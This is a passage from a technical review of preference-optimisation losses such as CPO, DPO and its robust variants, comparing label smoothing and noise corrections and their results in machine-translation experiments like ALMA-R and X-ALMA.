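| Summed | None | 1.088 | 0.088 |
| Summed | Preference term only | 1.078 | 0.078 |
| Summed | Both terms | 0.978 | −0.022 |

With the summed likelihood term, smoothing only the comparison reduces the push towards a possibly wrong answer by less than 1%. Smoothing both terms reduces it by 10%, but the last entry is then negative, so training also raises the probability of the dispreferred answer. At these settings this happens on every pair, however badly the policy ranks it, because the preference term pushes down by at most 0.09 and the smoothed likelihood term pushes up by 0.1. The likelihood term would be training the policy to imitate both translations, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Averaging the likelihood term removes most of this problem, but also most of the benefit.

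Smoothing both terms also has the drawback that, when w = 1, a policy that could fit one pair freely would give about 93% of its probability to y_w and 7% to y_l. That split is a reasonable estimate of which answer is better, but a poor way to write answers. A translator who is 90% sure that one version is better should use it every time, not switch to the other one time in ten. Doubt about a comparison is a reason for a smaller margin, but much less clearly a reason to imitate the answer that probably lost.

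A developer who can estimate the error rate ε_i for each pair could instead multiply that pair's likelihood term by 1 − 2ε_i, which falls to zero when the label is no better than chance. If ε is the same for every pair, this is equivalent to lowering cpo_alpha. This weighting would be simpler than smoothing the likelihood term and would never train on the dispreferred answer, but it is also untested.

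### Settings in software

In Hugging Face's TRL library, the CPO trainer's label_smoothing setting defaults to 0.0 in version 0.25.0. The default is the same in version 1.4.0, although Hugging Face had by then moved the trainer to the library's experimental section. Anyone who runs CPO with the defaults therefore gets Xu and colleagues' hard labels.

The documentation explains little about label_smoothing, calling it a "label smoothing factor" and adding that the default data collator, which assembles batches, requires it. The remark about the collator also appears under the maximum sequence length, so it is probably a copying error. The configuration also lists label_smoothing_factor, which the trainer inherits from Hugging Face's general training settings. This setting smooths each token's target over the whole vocabulary in ordinary supervised training, as in Szegedy's version, and probably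 has no effect on the preference term.

The CPO trainer offers several losses, and the documentation doesn't indicate which of them use label_smoothing. The formula applies directly to the sigmoid and SimPO options, since both end in log σ. The hinge loss and IPO, a squared loss, have no such term, and each already stops widening the gap at a finite point. Torchtune, a comparable library, has a smoothing parameter for its sigmoid DPO loss but not for its hinge loss, according to PyTorch's *Source code for torchtune.rlhf.loss.dpo*. The parameter defaults to 0, and a comment links it to a "conservative DPO loss". TRL's hinge and IPO options probably ignore label_smoothing too, but a developer should confirm this in the installed code before reporting a smoothed result.

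The documentation for TRL's DPO trainer, in a version later than 1.4.0, describes label_smoothing as a parameter of the robust DPO and EXO losses and doesn't mention the plain sigmoid loss. For robust DPO, which corrects for noise in a different way, Hugging Face treats the value as the probability that a label is flipped and gives 0.1 as typical. For EXO it recommends 0.001. Setting label_smoothing to 0.1 in both trainers may therefore not compare smoothed CPO with cDPO, because the DPO run could be using robust DPO or no smoothing at all, depending on the loss type and version.

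## Mislabelled pairs: label smoothing against other corrections

The two meanings of label_smoothing, conservative DPO (cDPO) and robust DPO (rDPO), change the loss in opposite directions. With ε = 0.1, cDPO adds 0.1z to the ordinary loss, which penalises a wide margin, while rDPO subtracts 0.125z, which rewards one. Developers use both on data with wrong labels, and both assume the same simple model of labelling errors.

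### How labels go wrong

In the random-flip model, each label starts out correct and is then reversed with a fixed probability f, whatever the two answers contain. This true flip rate is distinct from ε, the value a developer sets. Chowdhury and colleagues assume that f is below one half and that the developer knows it, though in practice they tune the value they use for it. A single rate covers both kinds of error because the order of the two answers is arbitrary and, as *ROPO* points out, swapping them turns one kind into the other.

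*ROPO* takes its figure of 20% to 40% noise from seven earlier papers, including the Llama 2 report, the UltraFeedback paper and a study of language models as judges. Most of these papers are about models, datasets or training methods, so the range probably mixes different measurements. Some of the figures may measure disagreement between raters, which is higher than the flip rate. Two independent raters who each err with probability f disagree with probability 2f(1 − f), so disagreement of 20% to 40% corresponds to a flip rate of 11% to 28%.

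Labels can also disagree because people's preferences differ. Suppose that 90% of people prefer y_w and that errors flip 10% of labels. The labels then favour y_w 82% of the time, as they would if 82% of people preferred it and nobody made mistakes. Collecting more labels on that pair cannot distinguish the two cases. Any correction for flips therefore relies on outside knowledge of f, or on assumptions about how errors vary between pairs.

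Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, consider it unrealistic to assume that the chance of an annotation error is the same for every pair, whatever its content, and they give each pair its own flip probability. If errors mostly occur on long or confusing answers, a uniform ε is too high for clear pairs and too low for doubtful ones.

### Random flips already smooth the labels

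Suppose ten people label the same pair, nine correctly and one the wrong way round, and let z be the margin in favour of the better answer. The nine correct labels each contribute −log σ(z) to the loss. The flipped label contributes −log σ(−z), which equals −log σ(z) + z. The average over the ten is

−log σ(z) + 0.1z,

which is the smoothed loss with ε = 0.1. Random flips at rate f have the same average effect as label smoothing with ε = f, even when the developer sets no smoothing at all.

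Smoothing these noisy labels as well counts the doubt twice, as it does when judges disagree. Chowdhury and colleagues object that this introduces a bias, because the expected smoothed loss on noisy labels differs from the ordinary loss on clean ones. They make the same objection to the exact noisy-label loss. The smoothed loss is an upper bound on this exact loss, but the bound is loose at wide margins. With ε = 0.1, the exact loss is 0.11 and the smoothed loss is 0.80 at z = 8. At z = −4, the exact loss is 2.17 and the smoothed loss is 3.62.

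The objection has little practical force for the exact loss. Xu, Ye and colleagues prove that the same policy minimises the exact loss on noisy data and the ordinary loss on clean data, provided that the flip probabilities are right. If 90% of people prefer y_w and 20% of labels are flipped, y_w wins 74% of the recorded comparisons. The exact loss is lowest when the policy gives y_w a 90% chance of being preferred, because the flips turn that 90% into the recorded 74%. Smoothing with ε = 0.2 leads to a 64% chance instead, so although both losses have the wrong expected value, only the exact loss leads to the right policy.

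### A loss that cancels the flips on average

rDPO corrects the value of the loss as well. Write L(w,l) for the ordinary loss on the pair as recorded and L(l,w) for the loss with the answers swapped. The aim is a corrected loss T whose average over flips equals the clean loss, whichever answer is really better:

(1 − ε)T(w,l) + εT(l,w) = L(w,l)

(1 − ε)T(l,w) + εT(w,l) = L(l,w)

Multiplying the first equation by 1 − ε and the second by ε, then subtracting, removes T(l,w) and gives

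T(w,l) = [(1 − ε)L(w,l) − εL(l,w)] / (1 − 2ε).

This is the loss that Chowdhury and colleagues propose. Since L(l,w) = L(w,l) + z, it simplifies to

L_rDPO = −log σ(z) − εz/(1 − 2ε).

In the ten-label example with ε = 0.1, the nine correct labels subtract 9 × 0.125z = 1.125z from the total loss. The flipped label adds z from the flip and 0.125z from the correction, which is also 1.125z, so the linear terms cancel and leave the clean loss.

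The cancellation occurs only when both kinds of label are present. On a single pair with one label, rDPO's loss falls without limit, to about −1 at z = 8 and −10 at z = 80 when ε = 0.1. The ordinary loss has no finite minimum either, but its slope approaches zero as the margin grows, while rDPO's slope is always steeper than −ε/(1 − 2ε). At ε = 0.4 the gradient weight is 2 + σ(−z), so the worst-ranked pair gets at most 1.5 times the weight of the best-ranked one. Training then comes close to raising one log-probability and lowering the other with the same weight on every pair.

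The table gives the margin that minimises each loss when ε = 0.2 and the true flip rate is 20%. The first column is for a pair labelled by many people, 90% of whom really prefer y_w, so the right margin is 2.20. The second column is for a pair with one label, which the policy can fit independently of all others.

| Loss | Best margin, many labels | Best margin, one label |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.05 | infinite |
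| Smoothed | 0.59 | 1.39 |
| Exact noisy-label | 2.20 | infinite |
| rDPO | 2.20 | infinite, with the loss unbounded below |

Smoothing and rDPO can therefore both be called robust, but to different problems. Smoothing limits the harm when a large model memorises individual labels, but it makes the margin too small when there is enough data to average out the errors. rDPO recovers the right margin given enough data but makes memorisation worse. Preference datasets usually have one label per pair, but what the model learns from one pair carries over to related pairs, so real training lies somewhere between the two columns.

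The theory behind rDPO belongs to the first column. Chowdhury and colleagues assume that the policy's scores are bounded, which rules out infinite margins, and prove that the error in its parameters is at most of order

(1/(1 − 2ε)) √(d/n)

for policies that are log-linear in fixed features, where d is the number of parameters and n the number of pairs. To reach the same accuracy as DPO on clean labels, rDPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs, which is 1.6 times at ε = 0.1, 2.8 times at 0.2 and 25 times at 0.4. With billions of trainable parameters and tens of thousands of pairs, √(d/n) is in the hundreds, so the bound offers little assurance.

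The correction also makes the loss noisier. At a fixed margin z, random label flips give rDPO's loss a standard deviation of about 0.4|z| when the flip rate ε is 0.1 and 2.4|z| when it is 0.4.

### Giving less weight to suspicious pairs

Neither smoothing nor rDPO tries to identify the wrong labels. Both shift the gradient weight by the same amount on every pair, down by ε for smoothing and up by ε/(1 − 2ε) for rDPO. *ROPO* argues that DPO's own weighting is the problem, because a policy that confidently contradicts a label may be right, and DPO gives such a pair the most weight. Its remedy is to add a second term to the loss:

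L_ROPO = c[−log σ(z) + ασ(−z)]

The number α is 14 in the main experiments, and c = 4α/(1 + α)² scales the largest gradient weight to 1.

Flipped labels don't move the minimum of the added term as long as the flip rate f is below one half, so the term doesn't need an estimate of f. Because σ(z) and σ(−z) sum to 1, the term's average over flips is f + (1 − 2f)σ(−z), which is the original term shifted and scaled down. At the minimum, however, the model gives a preference probability of 1 to whichever answer most people prefer, even if only 51% do. Like rDPO, the added term corrects for flips but not for this overconfidence.

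The next table shows the gradient weights at ε = 0.1. ROPO's weights are on a different scale, so only the ratios within its column can be compared with those in the other columns.

| Margin z | DPO | Smoothed | rDPO | Exact noisy-label | ROPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.982 | 0.882 | 1.107 | 0.124 | 0.306 |
| −2 | 0.881 | 0.781 | 1.006 | 0.430 | 0.585 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.625 | 0.400 | 0.996 |
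| 2 | 0.119 | 0.019 | 0.244 | 0.104 | 0.396 |
| 4 | 0.018 | −0.082 | 0.143 | 0.016 | 0.066 |

Only the values in the last two columns fall when the policy strongly contradicts the label. This protects against wrong labels, but it also slows learning on correctly labelled pairs that the policy gets badly wrong, because the margin alone is not enough to distinguish the two cases.

Xu, Ye and colleagues try to separate them with more information. Their method, flipping-aware DPO, uses the exact noisy-label loss with a separate flip probability for each pair. A logistic regression predicts this probability from the lengths of the answers, their log-probabilities and the policy's implicit rewards. Training alternates between updating the regression and updating the policy. When the predicted flip probability exceeds one half, the gradient reverses and the policy learns from the opposite label.

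This depends on a good early estimate. Their convergence proof for the regression assumes that the policy already predicts the true preferences, and the guarantee for the policy assumes that the flip probabilities are accurate. To get the early estimate, they fit the regression after an initial period of training, relying on evidence that networks learn general patterns before memorising errors.

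### Tests with flipped labels

rDPO's clearest success is on film reviews. Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large, which has under a billion parameters, to continue IMDb reviews with positive sentiment. A sentiment classifier supplied the true preferences, and they kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1. They trained on 10,000 pairs after flipping each label with probability 0.4. After 1,000 steps, the mean sentiment score was 0.99 for rDPO, 0.88 for DPO and 0.83 for cDPO. DPO trained on clean labels also scored 0.99.

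This task suits rDPO unusually well. The policy has to learn only one simple property, and up to six pairs come from the same four reviews, so errors on individual labels have a good chance of averaging out. The same conditions suit label smoothing poorly. With ε at the true rate of 0.4, the margin that minimises the smoothed loss on a single label is only 0.41, and the flipped labels reduce it further on average, so the loss pushes the policy only weakly away from its starting point.

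Smoothing did help when Chowdhury and colleagues fitted a separate reward model to the flipped labels and then used reinforcement learning. The final score was 0.78 with the ordinary loss, 0.87 with smoothing and 0.94 with the rDPO correction. They also cite earlier work by Wang and co-authors in which smoothing improved reward models trained on noisy data. Smoothing may be safer with a separate reward model because reinforcement learning can make up for a reward that is too flat, whereas in DPO flattening the margin changes the policy directly.

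Their second test used Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogue data with no added flips, so the true noise rate is unknown. The improvements in win rate over the starting model were as follows.

| Model | DPO | cDPO, ε = 0.1 | rDPO, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 22.20% | 18.34% | 24.32% |
| Llama-2-7B | 45.78% | 39.16% | 51.20% |

The comparison somewhat favours rDPO because Chowdhury and colleagues tuned ε only for that method. They tried four values, chose the best on part of the test set, and reused it for cDPO. Even so, cDPO's label smoothing did worse than no correction on both models.

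*ROPO* reports broader tests, with ε tuned separately for each method. They cover two 7-billion-parameter models (Mistral and Llama 2) and three datasets (UltraFeedback, Alpaca Comparison and Reddit summaries), with 0%, 20% or 40% of labels deliberately flipped. GPT-4 compared the outputs with those of an older OpenAI model or, for summaries, with the preferred answers in the data. The table averages the win rates over the six combinations of model and dataset.

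| Added flips | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | ROPO | cDPO beats DPO | rDPO beats DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65.3 | 59.9 | 63.4 | 74.9 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| 20% | 59.3 | 55.9 | 60.5 | 74.1 | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| 40% | 55.3 | 52.6 | 59.0 | 73.0 | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

On average, rDPO scores about two points below DPO without added flips and almost four above it when 40% of pairs are flipped. Smoothing also does better against DPO as noise rises, but it beats DPO only on Llama 2. On Reddit summaries with that model, it went from 4.6 points below DPO to 7.8 above as flips rose to 40%. With Mistral and UltraFeedback, it scored 24 points below DPO at 40%. Each score comes from 500 to 805 test prompts, so differences of a point or two could easily be chance.

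Two details complicate the comparison. DPO's score for Mistral on UltraFeedback without added label flips comes from a published model rather than a new run. The paper also prints the cDPO formula with its weights swapped, so that the reversed label gets weight 1 − ε. If the code had used that version, cDPO would have learned to prefer the worse answers, and adding flips should have helped it. But its win rate was lower with 40% flips than with none in five of the six settings, which suggests that the printed formula is a misprint.

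Only part of ROPO's lead comes from its handling of noise. It beats DPO by 16 to 22 points on summaries even with no labels flipped. *ROPO* interprets this as a sign that the original labels are noisy. But the method also discards the 20% of pairs with the highest loss and adds new pairs that use answers from the policy, so it trains on different data from the other methods. In a component test on Mistral and UltraFeedback with 40% of labels flipped, the new loss alone raised the win rate from 82.67% to 86.34%. Adding filtering raised it to 88.07%, and adding the new answers lowered it slightly to 87.70%. The paper calls filtering the most effective part, but in this test the loss contributed about twice as much.

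*ROPO* and Xu, Ye and colleagues both cite a finding by Gao, Alon and Metzler that 10% more noise can reduce performance by 30%, but in ROPO's experiments, flipping 20% of labels lowered DPO's performance by 1.5 to 14.4 points. Sensitivity to noise evidently depends heavily on the task and model.

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, test DPO-PRO, which trains against the worst preference probability within a set distance of the recorded one. With a hard label that distance is zero and the method reduces to DPO, so they suggest smoothing hard labels first. With ε = 0.1 and their robustness parameter at 0.1, the smoothed target of 0.9 becomes 0.81 if the policy agrees with the label and 0.99 if it disagrees. Compared with plain smoothing, this limits the policy's confidence more when it agrees with the label, but when it disagrees, it is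 pushed towards the label almost as strongly as with a hard label, even if the label is wrong and the policy's ranking is right.

The DPO-PRO experiments did not include label smoothing as a baseline, and their results are mixed. On UltraFeedback with a small Phi-3 model and 30% of labels flipped, the best DPO-PRO run won 27.8% of comparisons, behind DPO at 28.2% and another robust variant at 29.1%. This contradicts the paper's claim that DPO-PRO leads on this measure at every noise level. It did lead with 60% of labels flipped, winning 24.1% against DPO's 21.8%. At that rate most clear preferences are reversed, so a method can score better simply by learning less from the labels.

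### Labels that record how strong the preference is

Some datasets record a degree of preference, such as a 70% chance that y_w is better, instead of a bare winner. This solves one problem with uniform smoothing, since each pair can have its own ε, equal to one minus the recorded probability p. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) compares cDPO in this form with an alternative called geometric DPO (GDPO), which multiplies the margin instead of setting a target for it:

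L_GDPO = −log σ((2p − 1)z)

GDPO is DPO with β multiplied by 2p − 1 for each pair. The factor is 0.9 at p = 0.95, 0.1 at p = 0.55 and zero for a tie. GDPO differs from smoothing mainly in that it ignores tied pairs, while cDPO pulls their margins back to zero.

The experiments used Google's small PaLM 2-XS as the model to be trained and a larger PaLM 2 model to supply the soft labels and judge the results. The table gives the share of answers judged better than GPT-4's. All six datasets include pairs with only moderate preferences. The last three, which contain everyday plans such as the steps for going to see a film, have more of these pairs than the first three.

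| Dataset | DPO | cDPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 4.0% | 3.8% | 4.7% |
| Helpful dialogue | 16.2% | 16.1% | 19.8% |
| Harmless dialogue | 41.0% | 39.5% | 43.3% |
| Plans | 66.2% | 35.7% | 72.4% |
| Plans, strongest preferences removed | 67.6% | 44.6% | 72.4% |
| Plans, mostly weak preferences | 65.9% | 46.2% | 68.9% |

cDPO did slightly worse than DPO on the summaries and dialogue and far worse on the plans, even though its labels carried more information than DPO's. Yet it was the most accurate of the three, on average, at predicting which of two plans the labelling model preferred. DPO's accuracy fell from 94% on pairs like those in training to between 62% and 66% on pairs with answers from other models.

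*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* attributes this to a mismatch between modelling preferences and generating text. In its toy example, most of the training data lie in a region of low reward. cDPO estimates the preferences accurately, but the resulting policy still peaks in that region. DPO exaggerates the rewards, which moves the policy to better answers.

A simpler explanation may be that cDPO needed a smaller β. The best policy multiplies the reference probabilities by exp(r/β), so an accurate reward with a lower β can move the policy as far as an exaggerated one. Lowering β also widens the target gap, which for a soft label of 0.75 is 11 at β = 0.1 but 110 at β = 0.01. *ROPO* searched only β = 0.1 and 0.5, so its cDPO results may have the same weakness. Smoothing's poor record could therefore be partly due to β values that kept the policy too close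 to the reference.

### Whether ε has to match the flip rate

For rDPO the match matters, and errors in the two directions have different consequences. When the true flip rate is f and the developer sets ε, the average loss on pairs with a certain preference is

−log σ(z) + z(f − ε)/(1 − 2ε).

The linear term vanishes when the estimate ε equals the true flip rate f. If f is 0.2 and ε is 0.1, the term is a penalty of 0.125z, smaller than the 0.2z under DPO. If ε is 0.3 instead, the term becomes a reward of 0.25z, and the average loss has no minimum however many labels there are. Since nobody knows the flip rate of a real dataset exactly, a low estimate is safer.

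The best smoothing ε depends on how the policy uses the data. If the policy fits each label separately, setting ε to the flip rate f gives it the right confidence, because a label with no other evidence is correct with probability 1 − f. If the policy averages over many labels, any smoothing makes it less confident than it should be. *ROPO* shows that flips leave cDPO's optimum unchanged only at ε = 0.5, where the labels have no influence. It makes more sense to choose ε as a limit on confidence than as an estimate of noise, and to tune it together with β.

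### What should carry over to CPO

None of the results above comes from CPO or from label smoothing in any other policy loss without a reference model. The algebra also applies to CPO's preference term, because it depends only on z. Random flips penalise the margin in the same way, smoothing adds to the penalty, and rDPO's correction removes it on average.

The effect on the policy is different because a zero margin in CPO means the two answers are equally probable, whereas in DPO it means the policy matches its starting point. Suppose that 20% of labels are flipped, β is 0.1 and people agree completely about pair C, which starts with a gap of 50. With enough labels, DPO's loss is lowest at a gap of 64, while CPO's preference term alone would reduce the gap to 14. Noisy labels can thus make CPO weaken correct rankings even without smoothing, so a correction like rDPO's has more to repair.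 Similarly, a smoothed tie between a short answer and a long one pushes a CPO model to make them equally probable, whatever their lengths.

Methods that give suspicious pairs less weight look riskier in CPO than in DPO. In DPO every margin starts at zero, so a pair can look mislabelled only after training has changed the policy. CPO computes margins from the policy's raw log-probabilities, which depend heavily on length, so a pair can look mislabelled from the first step. When the preferred chat answer is much longer than the other, the exact noisy-label loss could effectively discard the pair even if the label is correct. Dividing log-probabilities by length, as SimPO does, would reduce this problem.

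The likelihood term needs its own correction, since a flipped label makes it train on the worse answer. Applying rDPO's formula to the whole CPO loss gives the likelihood part

−w[(1 − ε) log π_θ(y_w|x) − ε log π_θ(y_l|x)] / (1 − 2ε),

where w is again its coefficient. On average this restores the clean loss, but it also pushes down the dispreferred answer on every pair with a force that never fades. With w = 1 and ε = 0.1 that force is 0.125, more than the corrected preference term can exert at β = 0.1. It resembles the unlikelihood training that degenerated in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, so leaving the likelihood term uncorrected may be the safer choice when the dispreferred answers are still reasonably good.

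Smoothing may also help or hurt to a different degree in CPO. In DPO, it seems to do most harm by making the policy stop changing too early. CPO's likelihood term keeps moving the policy towards the preferred answers after the preference term has reached its target, so a moderate ε should do less harm on short answers than it did in the DPO experiments. For the same reason, it should give less protection when the preferred answers are wrong.

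## Results in machine translation

Neural scorers can rate a translation against its source sentence, so developers can label translation pairs without human annotators. Xu and colleagues did this for more than 90% of their data, so a wrong label in their experiment is usually a scorer's mistake. These mistakes are unlikely to resemble the random label flips that robust losses assume, because a scorer that overrates one style of translation will tend to do so consistently.

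### The ALMA-R experiment

The starting model was ALMA-13B-LoRA, which Xu and three co-authors built in 2023 by training Meta's Llama 2 first on text in several languages and then on high-quality human translations. For preference training, Xu and colleagues took 2,009 sentences per translation direction from FLORES-200, a collection of human translations. The ten directions were to and from English for German, Czech, Icelandic, Chinese and Russian.

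Each sentence had three candidate translations: one from GPT-4 (November 2023 version), one from ALMA-13B-LoRA itself, and the human reference. KIWI-XXL and XCOMET scored all three. The candidate with the highest average score became y_w, the one with the lowest became y_l, and the middle one was discarded.

For translation into English, ALMA's translation scored higher than the human reference on KIWI-XXL in 73% of sentences, and GPT-4's did in 79%. For translation out of English, the figures were 42% and 49%. Xu and colleagues base their objection to supervised fine-tuning on this result. In their example, a Chinese sentence names Haiti's Provisional Electoral Council in full, but the English reference gives only the abbreviation "CEP".

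Xu, Murray and colleagues (2024) mention in *X-ALMA*, a follow-up that extends the model to 50 languages, that all the languages in FLORES-200 share the same English source sentences. The English "reference" in that example is therefore the original, and the Chinese text is a translation of it that presumably spelled out the abbreviation. The scorers had good reason to prefer versions that follow the Chinese text, but their low scores for the original English are not evidence that human translators did poor work.

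Xu and colleagues added a small set of human judgments for English-to-German and English-to-Chinese translation. Evaluators compared Google Translate with GPT-4 on 2,112 sentences and judged 485 to be ties. The remaining 1,627 pairs brought the total to about 22,000. With 128 pairs in a batch, the single epoch of adapter training took only about 170 updates.

Xu and colleagues took their test sentences from WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, using the 2021 set for Icelandic and the 2022 sets for the other languages. The table adds two measures that need a human reference. BLEU counts the word sequences that a translation shares with the reference, and COMET-22 scores translations with a neural network.

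| System | Out of English: KIWI-XXL | Out of English: COMET-22 | Out of English: BLEU | Into English: KIWI-XXL | Into English: COMET-22 | Into English: BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 82.66 | 87.00 | 31.87 | 81.50 | 84.59 | 35.82 |
| Fine-tuning on preferred answers | 82.42 | 87.07 | 30.90 | 81.99 | 85.01 | 36.53 |
| DPO | 82.07 | 86.77 | 30.87 | 81.36 | 84.55 | 35.28 |
| CPO (ALMA-13B-R) | 85.74 | 87.74 | 27.03 | 82.43 | 85.21 | 35.45 |
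| GPT-4 | 83.83 | 87.68 | 33.23 | 82.60 | 85.63 | 37.09 |
| WMT winners | 84.81 | 88.40 | 38.98 | 81.19 | 85.60 | 43.55 |
| Human reference | 83.47 | – | – | 80.10 | – | – |

CPO raised the KIWI-XXL score by 3.08 points for translation out of English, above Xu and colleagues' 1.24-point threshold. The average gain into English was 0.93 points, mostly because of Chinese, which gained 2.76 points while the other four languages gained between 0.24 and 0.78. A 7-billion-parameter version showed the same pattern. Its score out of English rose from 80.80 to 83.34 after CPO and fell to 80.01 after DPO.

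CPO's margin over DPO comes more from the likelihood term than from removing the reference model. Xu and colleagues do not report searching for a better β for DPO, and they did not evaluate DPO or plain fine-tuning on the 2023 test sets. On those sets, CPO raised the average KIWI-XXL score across six translation directions from 76.00 to 78.97, compared with 77.72 for the competition winners.

### Better translations or better scores

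KIWI-XXL and XCOMET were used both to choose the training pairs and to evaluate the trained model, so part of the gain could come from learning to produce translations that these two metrics score highly. The BLEU scores are some reason to suspect this. In translation from English, CPO lowered BLEU by 4.84 points, while fine-tuning and DPO each lowered it by about one point.

Xu and colleagues reply that BLEU is outdated for strong systems because it penalises good translations for being worded differently from the reference. They cite Czech–English, where the WMT winner scores 17 BLEU points above GPT-4 although all three of their reference-free scorers rate GPT-4 higher. This is a good argument, but the conversion table behind their 1.24-point threshold also covers BLEU. According to the table, human judgements agree with a BLEU difference of 3.35 about 85% of the time, so the drop in BLEU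 suggests that people would prefer the starting model. The KIWI-XXL gain suggests the opposite, with over 90% agreement, but it is less trustworthy than usual because the model was trained on preferences chosen using KIWI-XXL.

In one of several checks, Xu and colleagues rebuilt the pairs with a single scorer and evaluated the results with the other. Between 76% and 91% of the gain carried over. Out of English, the KIWI-XXL score reached 85.43 when XCOMET alone chose the pairs and 85.87 when KIWI-XXL did. However, the two scorers belong to the same family and may make the same errors. BLEURT, a neural scorer from outside that family, compares translations with the reference. Its scores rose from 75.02 to 76.04 out of English and from 73.96 to 74.79 into English.

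They also argue that the scorers are hard to game, because DPO and fine-tuning on the same pairs did not raise the scores for translation out of English. This argument is weak because a training method that optimises its target better will also exploit the target's flaws better. We can therefore infer little from DPO's failure about why CPO succeeded.

The best evidence comes from human ratings. Four bilingual speakers each scored English translations of 100 Chinese sentences by the starting model and the CPO model, shown in random order, on a scale from 0 to 6. The average score was 4.86 for the starting model and 5.16 for the CPO model. Xu and colleagues count ties as wins for both models. If ties are not counted as wins, the CPO model won 37.5% of the comparisons and the starting model won 22.2%, or about 150 sentences against 89, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce.

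The translations improved, at least from Chinese into English. Of the five directions into English, this one had the largest KIWI-XXL gain. The raters saw no translations out of English, where BLEU fell most, and no output from DPO or fine-tuning. Their judgements therefore support the procedure as a whole, including the GPT-4 translations in the training data, but don't show how much the loss itself contributed.

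### What the dispreferred translation has to look like

In Xu and colleagues' test with randomly damaged dispreferred translations, the harm is even clearer in the XCOMET scores than in the KIWI-XXL scores. For translation out of English, the XCOMET score fell from 94.05 to 92.80, almost back to the starting model's 92.76. For translation into English, it fell from 89.11 to 88.23, slightly below the 88.40 from fine-tuning on the preferred translations alone. A policy that already writes grammatical sentences probably learns little from rejecting damaged ones.

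The human-labelled pairs made almost no difference. For translation out of English, removing them changed the KIWI-XXL score from 85.74 to 85.75 and the XCOMET score from 94.05 to 93.95. Into English, both scores were about 0.1 higher without them. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the many ties and possible bias among the evaluators, who sometimes preferred Google's version where an author of the paper preferred GPT-4's. Another explanation is that these pairs were only 7% of the data and covered two translation directions. The test is too small to show whether human labels are better or worse than a scorer's.

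Gisserot-Boukhlef, Rei and colleagues (2024), in *Is Preference Alignment Always the Best Option to Enhance LLM-Based Translation?*, repeated the experiment with the published code and settings, then varied where the translations came from. Their baseline scores differ from the original ones, so the numbers below are comparable only with each other. Every row uses pairs chosen with XCOMET. chrF resembles BLEU but counts shared character sequences.

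| Training | Out of English: XCOMET | Out of English: KIWI-XXL | Out of English: chrF | Into English: XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 91.91 | 81.17 | 49.49 | 87.80 |
| Fine-tuning on preferred answers | 92.38 | 81.67 | 50.28 | 89.13 |
| CPO, all three sources | 92.75 | 83.60 | 47.69 | 89.95 |
| CPO, no human references | 92.44 | 81.97 | 50.67 | 89.91 |
| CPO, no GPT-4 | 92.22 | 83.16 | 46.82 | 88.81 |
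| CPO, human reference always preferred | 86.97 | 80.01 | 39.81 | 81.95 |
| CPO, the model's own translations only | 92.87 | 83.47 | 49.11 | 89.58 |

CPO again beat fine-tuning on both neural scores and again lost overlap with the references when translating out of English. It also did better than fine-tuning on MetricX, a reference-based neural metric that was not used to choose the data. Out of English, CPO lowered the MetricX score from 1.83 to 1.64 (lower is better), while fine-tuning lowered it to 1.77. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues did not run DPO or ask people to rate the output.

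The loss of overlap comes from including human references among the candidates. Removing them lifted chrF above the starting model's score but cut the KIWI-XXL gain from 2.43 points to 0.80. Training on human translations therefore made the output share less wording with human translations but raised its KIWI-XXL score.

In another run, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues always used the human reference as the preferred answer and kept only sentences where XCOMET rated it above another candidate, so every preference label agreed with XCOMET. CPO still scored below the starting model on every metric in the table, including XCOMET. Fine-tuning on the same preferred translations scored 92.35 on translation from English, so the references were good enough to learn from.

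The contrast must cause the trouble. A model usually assigns a higher probability to its own output than to a human's, so many of these pairs probably started with a large negative gap, like pair B in the earlier examples, and CPO gives such pairs nearly full weight. If the preferred answer is always human and the dispreferred one always machine-generated, the policy can also lower the loss by avoiding the features of machine style, without learning which translation is more accurate. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues did not measure the gaps, so this explanation is untested.

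To fix this, they took both answers from the model itself. They sampled 50 translations of each sentence and chose a pair in which one scored above the model's usual output and the other below it. They built nine such datasets with different levels of quality. In the best one, preferred answers scored about 5% above the model's usual XCOMET score and dispreferred answers about 10% below it. Datasets with very poor dispreferred answers gave worse results, as the experiment with scrambled sentences would suggest. The resulting model (last row of the table) matched the neural scores of ordinary CPO in translation out of English and lost only 0.38 points of chrF instead of 1.80, with no need for GPT-4 or human references.

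### X-ALMA and over-rejection

The follow-up by Xu, Murray and colleagues treats the loss of overlap as a fault in the training method, which they call over-rejection, whereas the CPO paper advises researchers to stop using BLEU. Two good translations of a sentence may differ by only a few words, so lowering the probability of the whole dispreferred translation also lowers the probability of most of the preferred one. The policy then drifts towards other wordings, most of which are harmless, but some introduce errors.

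Unlike the original data, their training pairs were chosen without a scorer, to avoid grading a model with the same scorer that chose its pairs. The preferred answer was a human reference or, for languages with plenty of data, a GPT-4o revision of the model's output. The dispreferred answer was always the model's own output. A similar arrangement made CPO collapse in the experiments of Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues.

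The comparison below covers Estonian, Finnish, Japanese, Georgian, Korean and Chinese. KTO is a loss for training on single answers marked as good or bad, and ARPO is the new method.

| Training | Out of English: BLEU | Out of English: XCOMET-XL | Into English: BLEU | Into English: XCOMET-XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.5 | 80.3 | 32.1 | 77.4 |
| DPO | 0.7 | 51.1 | 7.1 | 64.6 |
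| DPO plus likelihood term | 23.5 | 80.0 | 27.8 | 77.4 |
| SimPO | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 8.9 |
| SimPO plus likelihood term | 23.3 | 78.7 | 26.6 | 76.5 |
| KTO plus likelihood term | 26.4 | 80.4 | 29.2 | 77.1 |
| ORPO | 23.0 | 75.9 | 22.7 | 70.8 |
| CPO | 22.2 | 79.9 | 26.5 | 77.0 |
| ARPO | 27.8 | 81.3 | 32.2 | 78.4 |

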